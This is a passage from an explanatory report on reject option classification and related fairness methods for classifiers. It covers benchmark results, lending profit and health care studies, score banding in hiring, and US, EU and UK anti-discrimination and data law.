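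The main measure was again the gap in error rates, which puts any method tuned to selection rates at a disadvantage. Unlike reject option classification, BiasGuard does nothing if the classifier does not use sex as an input, because switching a person's sex then never changes the decision. The earlier tests of deleted columns showed that such a classifier can still have nearly the same gap.

McConvey and colleagues compared six post-processing methods on the Ontario student records. They judged each method by three fairness measures and by how it shifted two kinds of mistakes between groups: missing students who need help, and using advisers' time on students who are doing well. The methods shifted these mistakes without consistently reducing the differences between groups, even where the fairness measures improved. Because the code for reject option classification and one other method chose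 the disadvantaged group by its size, the study is better evidence of how such a method can go wrong in practice than of how it compares with the other methods when set up correctly.

### Old data, small samples and shared code

The three large rankings, by Hort and colleagues, Biswas and Rajan, and Chen and colleagues, are not fully independent. All three relied on AIF360 for methods such as reject option classification, and their datasets overlap. A fault in AIF360's search would affect all three in the same way. According to Hort and colleagues, 90% of papers on fairness use no more than three datasets, so a method that happens to suit Adult or COMPAS can do well in many papers.

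Chen and colleagues split German Credit 50 times, with 300 people in each test set, but always drew them from the same 1,000 borrowers. With enough splits, even a tiny difference between two methods becomes statistically significant for those borrowers, though it may be absent or reversed for the next 1,000. In the ten splits by Biswas and Rajan, the gap in true positive rates typically varied by 4 points from one split to another, close to the 5 points that AIF360 allows by default. The variation was greatest on Titanic, with 891 passengers, and smallest on Home Credit, with about 300,000 applicants.

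The benchmarks measure accuracy against the original records, even if those records are biased. Apart from the Dutch census test, which used later outcomes, they do not distinguish a rule that corrects old discrimination from one that makes predictions worse.

The bank dataset records who subscribed to a product, and the medical dataset records how much care people used. As with Adult, these outcomes are not decisions about people, and no one was refused anything because of a score, so the results cannot show what happens to people whose decisions the rule reverses. Chen and colleagues would have preferred to test deployed systems, but companies rarely release the code or data.

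Resch (2025), in *Towards Fair AI Systems*, used 450,000 claims from an Austrian insurance company to predict which ones would suddenly become much more expensive, for example by needing at least ten times the reserve within a month. Resch applied reject option classification, equalised odds, a method that sets group-specific cut-offs, and one that changes the training. The sample is 450 times the size of German Credit, and the insurer has a practical use for the predictions. It is less clear which prediction favours the customer, because being flagged as a costly claim could bring closer scrutiny or quicker attention. Someone must decide which prediction counts as the better outcome before reject option classification can be applied.

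## Results in lending and health care

Most benchmark rankings give every wrong prediction the same weight. But a lender loses more on some errors than on others, and in a care programme, overlooking a patient at risk usually does more harm than offering unneeded help. Studies of lending have measured the financial cost of reject option classification. There is less evidence from health care, and most of it concerns other methods.

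### How unequal costs move the band

Moldovan (2022), in *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring*, set the costs of lending errors after talking to a Romanian bank. A repaid loan earns 34% of the amount lent, and a default loses 90% of it. If an applicant will repay with probability p, each euro lent has an expected profit of

0.34p − 0.90(1−p) = 1.24p − 0.90,

which is positive only when p is above 0.73.

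Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, assume much smaller losses. In their model, a repaid loan earns 26.64%. The lender recovers everything from 55% of defaulters and nothing from 10%, and losses on the rest are spread evenly between these extremes. The average loss on a default is 27.5%, which puts the break-even score at 0.275/(0.275 + 0.2664), or 0.51, so a band around 0.5 suits this lender, though not the Romanian bank.

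The next table uses the Romanian costs and a margin of 0.10. The last column gives the expected loss per euro requested, compared with the more profitable decision.

| Band | Applicant | Decision | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.60 | Disadvantaged, 0.45 | approve | 0.34 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | Advantaged, 0.55 | refuse | 0 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | Advantaged, 0.65 | approve | 0.09 |
| 0.63 to 0.83 | Disadvantaged, 0.68 | approve | 0.06 |
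| 0.63 to 0.83 | Advantaged, 0.78 | refuse | 0.07 |

Approving disadvantaged applicants in the lower band is expensive, while refusing advantaged ones costs the lender nothing because their loans would lose money anyway. Both changes cost little when the band is centred on the break-even score.

### Profit on seven loan datasets

Kozodoi and colleagues compared eight fairness methods on seven sets of loan records, treating applicants under 25 as the disadvantaged group. They trained and validated on 60% of each dataset and tested on the other 40%, and combined each post-processing method with four kinds of classifier. For reject option classification, they tried allowing gaps of 10, 20 and 30 percentage points and chose among them by profit on the validation data.

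The results for reject option classification varied widely. The changes in profit below are calculated from the published averages for each dataset.

| | Loans | Default rate | Selection-rate gap, in points | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 30% | 31 → 11 | −48% |
| Benelux lender | 3,123 | 33% | 35 → 7 | −24% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 23,531 | 23% | 12 → 5 | −20% |
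| British lender | 30,000 | 4% | 31 → 6 | +1% |
| PAKDD competition | 50,000 | 26% | 43 → 8 | −42% |
| GMSC | 150,000 | 7% | 25 → 6 | −4% |
| Home Credit | 307,511 | 8% | 33 → 5 | −5% |

Profit fell by at least 20% on the four datasets where more than a fifth of borrowers defaulted, and by 5% or less on the other three. This makes sense because changing who gets a loan affects profit less when nearly everyone repays.

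Kozodoi and colleagues also average each method's results over all the datasets. In their study, Platt scaling recalibrates the scores separately for each group. The disparate impact remover alters the columns of the training data so that they no longer reveal group membership. The prejudice remover and the meta fair algorithm act during training.

| | Profit | Selection-rate gap | Gap in error rates |
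|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option classification | −31% | −75% | −75% |
| Reweighing | −23% | −66% | −61% |
| Adversarial debiasing | −14% | −9% | −3% |
| Disparate impact remover | −11% | −5% | −5% |
| Meta fair algorithm | −7% | +7% | +21% |
| Prejudice remover | −4% | −12% | −9% |
| Platt scaling | −27% | +85% | +108% |
| Equalised odds | −60% | −26% | +11% |

Reject option classification narrowed both gaps the most and was better than equalised odds on every measure. Kozodoi and colleagues consider it the most suitable of the three post-processing methods. They suggest the prejudice remover for lenders willing to replace their classifier, which may require a regulator's approval. The prejudice remover costs far less profit but leaves most of the gap.

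The 31% loss of profit is higher than the average of the seven losses in the first table, about 20%. The 31% figure is an average of the percentage changes for individual models, so a few models with tiny initial profits may have raised it.

A bigger problem is that the published profit formula adds the interest when a good borrower gets a loan and also subtracts it when a good borrower is refused. A wrong refusal therefore makes a difference of 53 cents per euro instead of 27, which lowers the break-even score from 0.51 to 0.34. Elkan found the same kind of mistake in the German Credit cost matrix.

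Even under this formula, a lender that approved everyone would earn about 10 cents per euro on German Credit and 24 cents on the British data, compared with published profits of 5 cents and 2 cents without any fairness method. Approving everyone would be more profitable than every method on all seven datasets. The published acceptance rates are all between 55% and 62%, although 96% of the British borrowers repaid. The published profits may still help to compare the methods, but they are poor estimates of what a real lender would earn.

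Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that a lender can become much fairer at little cost. Reducing the gap in error rates to below 20 percentage points lowered profit by 4.9% on average, while eliminating it lowered profit by more than 35%. These figures come from the combinations of method and classifier that did best on the test data. A lender has to choose a combination beforehand, so it should expect somewhat worse results.

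They also found that the selection-rate gap and the error-rate gap rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.95. This is consistent with the theorems on conflicting fairness measures, which are about meeting several measures exactly. The correlation is partly due to how the measures are defined. Their error measure averages the gaps in true and false positive rates, and a group's selection rate is a weighted average of the same two rates.

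They prefer equalising error rates to equalising selection rates, because a loan is not always good for the person who gets it. Someone who defaults is left with debt and will find it harder to borrow again. If a lender equalises selection rates between groups with different repayment rates, more people in the disadvantaged group will default.

### Romanian consumer loans

Moldovan compared 12 methods on German Credit and on 21,568 loans from the Romanian bank, again dividing applicants at age 25. Of the Romanian borrowers, only 4% were under 25 and 5.7% defaulted. The unadjusted classifier, a logistic regression, had an approval rate 59 percentage points higher for older applicants than for younger ones.

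The published profits fit the profit per euro lent, not the formula printed in the paper. For example, one method had a balanced accuracy of 50% and a profit of 26.9%. Approving everyone would earn 0.943 × 34% − 0.057 × 90%, which is also 26.9%. Profit per euro lent leaves out the profit a bank misses by refusing good borrowers. The last two rows of the table correct for this, but they are approximate because they are calculated from the published profits and balanced accuracies.

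| | Romanian loans | German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap, in points | 59 → 1 | 26 → 4 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.776 → 0.714 | 0.712 → 0.711 |
| Profit per euro lent | 32.1% → 31.3% | 15.7% → 11.9% |
| Share of applicants approved | 71% → 65% | 58% → 73% |
| Profit per euro requested | 22.9% → 20.4% | 9.2% → 8.7% |

On the Romanian data, reject option classification seems to barely reduce profit per euro lent, but total profit falls by about a tenth because the bank makes fewer loans. On the German Credit data, profit per euro lent falls by a quarter, but total profit falls by only about 6% because the bank lends more.

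The Romanian bank would have earned even more, 26.9% per euro requested, by approving everyone. The unadjusted classifier refused 29% of applicants, five times the share who default. A cut-off chosen for balanced accuracy would cause this many refusals, because it would be near 0.94, the share of borrowers who repay, while the bank breaks even at 0.73. Such a high cut-off may also explain much of the 59-point gap, since repayment rates differed by only 20 points between the age groups.

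About 41 of every 1,000 applicants are under 25. The adjustment raised approvals in this group from about 6 to 26 and lowered approvals of older applicants by about 80. Here too, moving the small group's cut-off further and leaving the large group's almost where it was would have changed fewer decisions.

The adjustment also reversed a gap in approval rates among people who would default. The published measures imply that the classifier approved young defaulters about 22 percentage points less often than older ones before the adjustment, and about 28 points more often after it. Kozodoi and colleagues worry about this harm. But each test set contained only about 30 young defaulters, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

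Reweighing lost less balanced accuracy on the Romanian loans, ending at 0.764, but left a gap of 13 points. Calibrated equalised odds cannot be judged on these loans, because its row in the results table is identical to another method's and contradicts the text.

### Chaining several methods

A lender could also combine methods, for example by reweighing the training data and then relabelling doubtful cases. *The more the merrier* tested such pairs of methods on the German Credit dataset and on 50 simulated datasets of 5,000 people each. It measured accuracy and gaps in error rates, but not profit.

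Reject option classification gave erratic results. In the simulation, reject option classification alone was 82% accurate and reweighing alone was 61% accurate, but the two together were 49% accurate. On German Credit, reject option classification was 64% accurate and the prejudice remover 61%, and together they were 67% accurate.

These accuracies should be compared with the accuracy of approving everyone. In the simulated data, 17% of people default, so approving everyone is 83% accurate and leaves no gap of any kind between the groups. The pair of methods that the paper calls one of the best solutions also had an accuracy of 83% and a gap of zero, so it may have approved everyone. On German Credit, approving everyone is 70% accurate, and no method or pair did better when age was the only protected attribute. The cut-offs were chosen to maximise the average accuracy in the two groups, and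 approving almost everyone does well on that measure when most people repay.

The paper also tested ways of merging two protected attributes into one. In the simulation, reject option classification lost little accuracy when people with either attribute counted as disadvantaged, but it lost nearly 25% when only people with both counted. This difference is a reason to test several definitions of the disadvantaged group, although results this close to the baseline are weak evidence for any of them.

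### When a flag is the favourable outcome

In health care, a classifier often selects patients for extra help. Being flagged as high-risk is then the favourable outcome, even though the predicted event is bad. A patient who needs help but isn't flagged is in the same position as a good borrower who is refused a loan.

In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) study opioid treatment programmes, where patients who stop treatment early are at higher risk of relapse and overdose. Flagging a patient as likely to stop could bring them appointment reminders, counselling, help with transport or support from someone who has recovered, but many programmes cannot afford to offer these to everyone. Flagging the wrong patient wastes some of that support and may lead to unnecessary monitoring or stigma.

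As in the Ontario college example, choosing the wrong favourable outcome can take help away from the people the rule is meant to benefit. If a hospital sets "no early dropout" as the favourable prediction, the rule will remove flags from disadvantaged patients near the cut-off.

Wang and colleagues also predicted which patients would stay for more than 180 days. For that prediction, patients with low scores are the ones who might need help. The models overestimated early dropout among Black patients and long stays among older patients. If programmes used these predictions to allocate support, they would flag more Black patients than necessary and leave some older patients without help.

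The study used 366,825 records of outpatient treatment in the United States from 2015 to 2019. It tested group-specific cut-offs and reweighing, which acts during training, but did not test reject option classification. The methods narrowed some gaps, often by increasing errors for other groups or reducing overall performance.

### A fixed number of places

A care programme with a fixed number of places cannot widen the band freely. Suppose a programme has 100 places for 1,000 patients, 800 in the advantaged group and 200 in the disadvantaged group. With a cut-off of 0.60, it flags 90 advantaged and 10 disadvantaged patients. The scores are calibrated, and near the cut-off each 0.01-wide range of scores contains four advantaged patients and one disadvantaged patient.

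| | Original cut-off | Equal margins of 0.05 | Cut-offs of 0.625 and 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged patients flagged | 90 (11.3%) | 70 (8.8%) | 80 (10%) |
| Disadvantaged patients flagged | 10 (5%) | 15 (7.5%) | 20 (10%) |
| Places used | 100 | 85 | 100 |
| Change in patients reached who need help | – | −9.6 | −0.6 |

Equal margins leave 15 places empty without closing the gap. The advantaged group has four times as many patients near the cut-off, so the rule removes 20 flags and adds only five. About ten fewer patients who need help receive it.

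In the last column, ten places move from one group to the other, which closes the gap. The average risk is about 0.61 among patients who lose a place and about 0.55 among those who gain one, so the programme reaches 0.6 fewer people who need help. Reject option classification can produce the same result with a band from 0.50 to 0.625, centred on 0.5625. To find this band, the programme has to search for a cut-off and margin that fill exactly 100 places, a limit that AIF360 does not offer.

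If the number of patients flagged must stay the same, every place given to one group comes from the other. Helping more patients from the disadvantaged group without taking help from anyone else requires more places.

### Tests in hospitals and on medical records

NYC Health + Hospitals, New York City's public hospital system, has compared reject option classification with group-specific cut-offs. In *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, Mackin, Major and colleagues (2025) examined two classifiers in the system's electronic medical records, one predicting emergency visits for asthma and the other unplanned readmissions. The team wanted to reduce differences between groups, defined by race or ethnicity, sex, language and insurance, in the share of at-risk patients the classifiers missed. A 2026 conference summary, HIMSS's *Equitable Healthcare*, appears to describe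 the same project.

Group-specific cut-offs worked best. According to HIMSS, they significantly reduced these differences while maintaining accuracy and the rate of alerts. They also suit attributes with more than two categories, such as language and insurance, better because each category can have its own cut-off. The team found the documentation of existing open-source tools sparse and outdated, and wrote its own code in R.

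Dang, Campello and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare*, tested seven post-processing methods, including reject option classification, with three kinds of classifier. Four of their datasets are medical, covering diabetes, heart disease, depression and medical spending. They tuned reject option classification to equal opportunity, so that it would identify at-risk patients equally often in both groups. They found that narrowing the gap between groups for one attribute can widen it for another, depending on the method and on how the attributes are related.

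Dang and colleagues also prefer adjustments that keep at least 90% of the original performance, and suggest keeping close to 99% where the stakes are high. Reject option classification kept 92% of the original balanced accuracy on the Romanian loans.

A test on stroke data shows why the choice of fairness measure matters in medicine. Martini and Berton, in *Fairness Analysis in AI Algorithms in Healthcare*, tested equalised odds and group-specific cut-offs, but not reject option classification. When they equalised the shares of younger and older people predicted to have a stroke, the gap fell from 36 percentage points to 2 and accuracy fell from 89% to 78%. Strokes are much more common in old age, so equalising these shares means overlooking older people at risk or flagging many younger people who are not. Reject option classification would have the same problem if its target were equal selection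 rates.

The accuracies are also a poor guide to how accurate the predictions would be for real patients. Only about 4% of people in the original data had had a stroke, but Martini and Berton raised this share to 50% by removing some records and adding artificial ones.

### No evidence from live use

None of these studies reports using reject option classification for live decisions. The lending studies used old loans, and the New York team preferred group-specific cut-offs. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. All were retrospective, and none had evaluated its method in a real clinical setting. Eight used post-processing, but none of the eight used reject option classification. Most of the 35 reported that they reduced bias, which shows that the methods can work on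 old records but does not show that patients benefit.

Old loan records also don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. Reject option classification would approve some people whom the lender has always refused, so their repayment rate can only be estimated until they get loans.

Hospitals have a different problem. If help keeps a flagged patient out of hospital, the prediction of readmission looks wrong even though the flag led to the help. To measure the benefit, a hospital would need to compare similar patients with and without the help, for example by drawing lots among those near the cut-off when there are too few places.

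A hospital can first run the model on current patients without sending alerts to staff, which Gadhoumi and colleagues call silent evaluation. For reject option classification, this would show how many flags the rule adds and removes each week, and whether the gap between groups stays closed as the mix of patients changes. A lender could do the same with new applications before using the rule to decide any of them.

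## Whose decisions change, and what the law allows

A silent trial gives a lender a list of the people whose results reject option classification would change. Whether the lender may change results by group depends on the country, the kind of decision and the attribute that defines the groups. American, British and EU law mostly rule out an automatic preference for one group.

### Who gains, who loses and who is left out

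Suppose women are the disadvantaged group and θ = 0.6. Paul scores 0.55 and Maria scores 0.45. The classifier would approve Paul and refuse Maria, but the rule reverses both decisions. If the scores are calibrated, there is a 30% chance that only Paul would have repaid and a 20% chance that only Maria would. In the remaining half of cases they would both repay or both default, so the swap doesn't change the number of good loans. The rule can approve a lower-scoring applicant and refuse a higher-scoring one only if they belong to different groups.

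The rule helps only people who were already close to approval, so a woman who scores 0.20 gains nothing. In the earlier example with 200 applicants in each group, the classifier refused 26 members of the disadvantaged group who would have repaid. Sixteen of them scored around 0.4, and the rule approved them at θ = 0.65. The other ten scored around 0.1 and still got no loan, even though the selection-rate gap had closed. If biased records lower some women's scores a lot, those women fall below the band and the rule doesn't help them, even though they have the strongest complaint.

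Not everyone who gets a loan benefits from it. In that example, the rule approved 40 disadvantaged applicants, 24 of whom would default and be left with the debt.

### Unequal treatment or a correction

Paul can object that the bank would have approved a woman with his score. He lost the loan because he is a man, and that is true no matter how few errors the rule adds.

The answer to Paul is that the score may not measure men and women by the same standard. In the model of the biased admissions officer, bias adds a fixed amount b to every man's score and subtracts b from every woman's. If b is 0.05, Paul and Maria would both have scored 0.50 without the bias. If b is 0.10, Maria would have scored 0.55 and Paul 0.45, so the rule restores the right order. If b is zero, the rule reverses an order that was already right. Nobody observes b directly, so much of the disagreement is about how large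 it is.

Even good evidence about b would not fully answer Paul, because the rule makes the same adjustment for everyone in a group, including men whose scores never benefited from bias. A man from a poor district may have lost more from biased records than he gained from being a man. The rule adjusts only for sex, so it refuses him anyway.

### Raising one group without lowering the other

Refusing Paul a loan helps Maria only if the bank is short of money to lend. Philosophers call it levelling down when a change makes some people worse off, and nobody better off, for the sake of equality, and the refusals in the advantaged group are open to this criticism. The bank could avoid them by closing the gap only through extra approvals in the disadvantaged group, but this can be expensive, as in the example of the same 400 applicants.

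| | Reject option classification, θ = 0.65 | Only add approvals | Only withdraw approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals withdrawn | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Good borrowers among them | 24 | – | 60 |
| Approvals added | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| Defaulters among them | 24 | 60 | – |
| Selection rate in both groups | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Accuracy (84% before) | 80% | 74% | 74% |

To close the gap without refusing anyone it would otherwise have approved, the bank has to approve 40 disadvantaged applicants who score around 0.1, and 36 of them would default. It could instead stop at the edge of the band, approving only the 40 who score around 0.4. Nobody would lose a loan, accuracy would be 82%, and the gap would halve from 40 points to 20. For a lender that can afford the extra loans, this seems easier to defend than refusing people to make the percentages match. It isn't possible when the number of places is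 fixed, as in a care programme or a round of promotions.

Adding approvals doesn't remove the difference in treatment. A man who scores 0.45 still gets no loan while Maria does, so he now has the complaint that Paul had.

### Score banding in hiring

Psychologists have argued about a similar practice for more than 30 years. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service ranked job seekers' aptitude test scores within their own racial group, so a black and a white applicant with the same raw score could get very different ranks. A National Academies committee recommended that score adjustments keep a role, but Congress outlawed them in 1991. Course notes in Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification* describe score banding as the alternative that came next.

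Cascio, Outtz, Zedeck and Goldstein proposed it in the same year. Its premise, as Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg explain, is that no test is perfectly reliable, so two applicants' scores may differ only because of measurement error. The employer treats applicants who score within a certain distance of the best score as tied and chooses among them on other grounds, such as experience, training and, in some schemes, group membership.

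The width of the band depends on the test's reliability, r, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, the usual estimate of the error in one score is s√(1−r). The error in the difference between two scores is √2 times as large, and an employer who wants 95% confidence multiplies it by 1.96:

band width = 1.96 × √2 × s√(1−r).

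With s = 10 and r = 0.9, the band is 8.8 points wide. If the best applicant has 95 points, everyone with at least 87 counts as tied for first place. The next table assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the top of the band is two standard deviations above the average.

| Reliability | Band width, in points | Share of applicants at or above the band's lower edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6.2 | 8% |
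| 0.90 | 8.8 | 13% |
| 0.80 | 12.4 | 22% |
| 0.70 | 15.2 | 31% |

*Potential Effects of Banding as a Function of Test Reliability* concludes that when a test has moderate or low reliability, the band is likely to be wider than a standard deviation and to include much of the applicant pool. Oddly, this gives an employer with a less reliable test more freedom to choose on other grounds.

Schmidt argued in 1991 that all banding is illogical because it ignores large differences inside the band but gives weight to tiny ones at its edge. In the example, 95 and 87 count as equal but 87 and 86 do not. *Evaluating the Logical Critique of Banding* accepts the inconsistency but replies that many other decision systems share it. A pass mark of 70, for instance, separates 69 from 70 and treats 70 and 95 alike.

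I would be a mistake to read "tied" as "equally good", and this is the more damaging objection.

Two applicants who are 8 points apart on the test with r = 0.9 fall within one band, but the higher scorer has about a 95% probability of being the better of the two, if abilities and errors both follow bell curves. A difference too small to pass a significance test can still be the best information the employer has. Gasperson, citing earlier work by Dudek, also argues that the usual formula for the error in a score is wrong. Campion, Outtz and colleagues (2001) set out the views of proponents, critics and neutral observers in *The controversy over score banding in personnel selection*, without trying to settle the dispute.

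Reject option classification is harder to defend as a way of breaking ties. People fall in the band because their repayment is hard to predict, but the bank may still have enough data to tell their scores apart. The bank also widens the band until the gap between groups closes, however large or small the error in the scores is.

### American court rulings on banding

In *Officers for Justice v. Civil Service Commission* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed San Francisco to group the scores of police officers seeking promotion into bands. The city could consider race within a band, but only as one factor among several. It was acting under a court-approved settlement of an earlier discrimination case.

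Another appeals court upheld banding in *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago* (2001), comparing it to turning number grades into letter grades. Everyone's score goes through the same conversion, so banding is not in itself an adjustment by race. The court added that adopting bands to make black candidates' scores look higher would be unlawful.

The Supreme Court took up that warning in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about firefighters in New Haven. The Court said the city would have broken the 1991 ban if it had looked at the results and then introduced bands to improve minority candidates' scores. A bank or employer that tunes θ until the selection-rate gap disappears does something very similar. None of the three rulings approved a scheme in which group membership alone decides who gets the favourable outcome inside the band.

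### Hiring tests in the United States

The 1991 ban, section 2000e-2(l) in govinfo's *Title 42*, forbids employers selecting applicants to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, "use different cutoff scores" for them or otherwise alter their results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since reject option classification is equivalent to a cut-off of 1−θ for one group and θ for the other, an automatic preference inside the band would break the ban. Lowering one group's cut-off and leaving the other's unchanged, so that nobody loses a job offer, would also break it.

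It would probably not help an employer much to argue that a score calculated from a CV is not a "test", a term that the section does not define. Another subsection makes it unlawful for race or sex to be a motivating factor in any employment practice, even alongside other factors, and business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that members of majority groups need no stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a claim, so someone in Paul's position could sue under the same rules.

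Specialists have disagreed about how far the ban extends. Portland State University's notes on a 1994 article by Sackett and Wilk describe the ban as open to interpretation. The notes interpret it as forbidding employers from adjusting scores afterwards solely to remove a group difference, but allowing them to consider group membership if this makes the test more accurate without widening the difference. The statute contains no such exception. Even under the notes' reading, an employer would need evidence that the scores underrate one group, and a gap in selection rates is not evidence of that.

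The same law also makes a test that disproportionately excludes one group unlawful unless the employer shows that it is job-related and necessary. Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses a suitable alternative. An employer whose test has this effect is safer looking for another test or a different cut-off for everyone. The law expressly does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance.

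### Lending in the United States

Lenders face a broader ban, which isn't limited to tests. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for, implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's *Rules concerning evaluation of applications* (2017) bar lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless the law otherwise permits or requires it. The ban therefore still applies if a lender leaves sex out of the classifier and uses it only in the final step. For ordinary loans, an automatic preference by race or sex would be unlawful.

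Age is a partial exception. A lender may consider an elderly applicant's age to favour that applicant, so approving elderly people inside the band could be legal. The exception doesn't cover refusing younger people inside the band, because that would count their age against them. It doesn't cover favouring the young either, so an American lender could not simply copy the lending studies by Kozodoi and colleagues and by Moldovan, which treated applicants under or around 25 as the disadvantaged group.

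Many lenders also lack data on applicants' race or sex. The FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, guidance from a US banking regulator, explains that lenders generally may not ask for this information, with exceptions such as monitoring that the law requires. The CFPB's rules also let lenders collect it to test themselves for discrimination. A lender that collects the information for these purposes can measure the gap in outcomes between groups but may not use it to decide who gets a loan.

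Until 2026, a for-profit lender could also set up a special purpose credit programme for a class of people who would otherwise probably be refused or get worse terms, and it could define that class by race or sex. Such a programme might have covered approvals just below the cut-off, but hardly the refusals just above it. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) barred for-profit programmes from using race, colour, national origin or sex as criteria. For other protected traits, such as religion, the lender now needs evidence that each participant would be refused because of that trait, and a score of 0.45 is not such evidence.

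The 2026 rule also removed the "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could be unlawful because of its unjustified effect on a protected group. The test had given lenders a legal reason to narrow gaps between groups. Mortgage lenders still have that reason, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows claims based on effects. The CFPB's new commentary still forbids neutral criteria that stand in for protected traits if the lender uses them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". For example, a lender could not favour long-haired applicants to approve more women.

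Lawyers disagree about whether the CFPB had the power to make these changes. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) opened the first lawsuit in May, and Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) announced a second, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs in the first case didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. The blog predicts appeals and says the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls the outcome unclear.

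If the plaintiffs win, the effects test and the wider credit programmes could return. Reject option classification by race or sex would still be illegal for ordinary loans, because that ban is older than the 2026 rule and applies whoever wins.

### Equally qualified candidates in the EU

European law allows some preferences, but few automatic ones. The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Case C-409/95* (1997), known as Marschall after the German teacher who brought it. Marschall applied for promotion, but the district authority decided to appoint a woman. Official assessments rated the two equally qualified, and fewer women than men worked in that career bracket. The state's law gave women priority in such cases.

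The European Court of Justice accepted the priority on the condition that the law guarantees every equally qualified man an objective assessment. The assessment must consider all criteria specific to the candidates and override the priority if any of them tilts the balance in his favour. Those criteria must not discriminate against women. The Independent reported at the time that this condition distinguished the case from an earlier one from Bremen, where the preference was automatic. A later ruling, Badeck, applied the same condition to a plan for advancing women in public service, according to a summary by Lexploria, a legal research service.

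Reject option classification fails this condition because it selects Maria without taking anything else about Paul into account. It also fails the earlier requirement of equal qualifications, because 0.45 and 0.55 are not equal. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the court rejected a Swedish rule that worked in almost exactly the same way. The rule effectively created a band by requiring universities to prefer a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better one, provided that the difference in merit was not too great.

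An employer could instead send the people in the band to a panel that assesses each one and considers sex only if candidates are still equal. Lawyers could then argue about how close two candidates must be to count as equal. The rulings also concern public employment, and it is less clear how strictly the court would apply them to loans.

### Section 159 of the UK Equality Act

British law has a similar tie-break for recruitment and promotion. Under section 159 of the *Equality Act 2010*, an employer who reasonably thinks that people with a protected characteristic are at a disadvantage or under-represented may treat one of them more favourably than another candidate. This is allowed only if the favoured person is "as qualified as" the other, the employer has no policy of favouring the group, and the step is a proportionate way to reduce the disadvantage or raise participation.

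Software that always favours one group is a clear example of a policy, so an automatic preference fails the condition about policies even if the band is so narrow that everyone in it is equally qualified. DavidsonMorris' *Positive Action vs Positive Discrimination*, a law firm's guide, also places any standing rule of automatic preference outside section 159.

An employer that used a very wide band has already lost a case over the condition about qualifications. Cheshire Police treated all 127 candidates who had passed its interview stage as equally qualified, then gave preference to under-represented groups. Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man, sued after the force rejected him. Stone King's *Employment Tribunal decides its first case on the use of Positive Action* (2019) reports that the tribunal unanimously found direct discrimination. DLA Piper describes it as the first reported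 tribunal case on section 159, and a tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, so how similar two candidates must be is still open to argument.

Section 159 doesn't apply to loans. Section 158 is more general and allows proportionate action to overcome a disadvantage. To rely on it, a bank would have to show that refusing Paul was proportionate even though it could have approved Maria without refusing him.

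### Sensitive data and bias correction in the EU

To favour a group, the bank also has to know who belongs to it. EU data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, religion, health and some other traits, but not to data on sex or age. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, added Article 4a to the EU's AI Act. This article permits the use of specially protected data to detect and correct bias.

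DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a provider of a high-risk system may use the data only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must limit re-use and access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the permission also covers other providers and deployers. European data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for strict necessity to remain the standard, according to National Law Review.

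These conditions suit a one-off audit much better than reject option classification. A bank could use ethnic data to find a gap, retrain its classifier and then delete the data. Reject option classification needs every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it is in use, so the correction is never complete and the bank never reaches the point of deletion. A lawyer could argue that each decision is a separate correction, after which the bank deletes that applicant's data. Article 4a doesn't obviously exclude this reading, but the bank would still have to show that no method could correct the gap without using ethnic data at decision time.

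Even then, Article 4a would only permit the bank to process the data. Equality law determines whether the bank may refuse someone because of their ethnicity, and the general data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions based on special categories of data.
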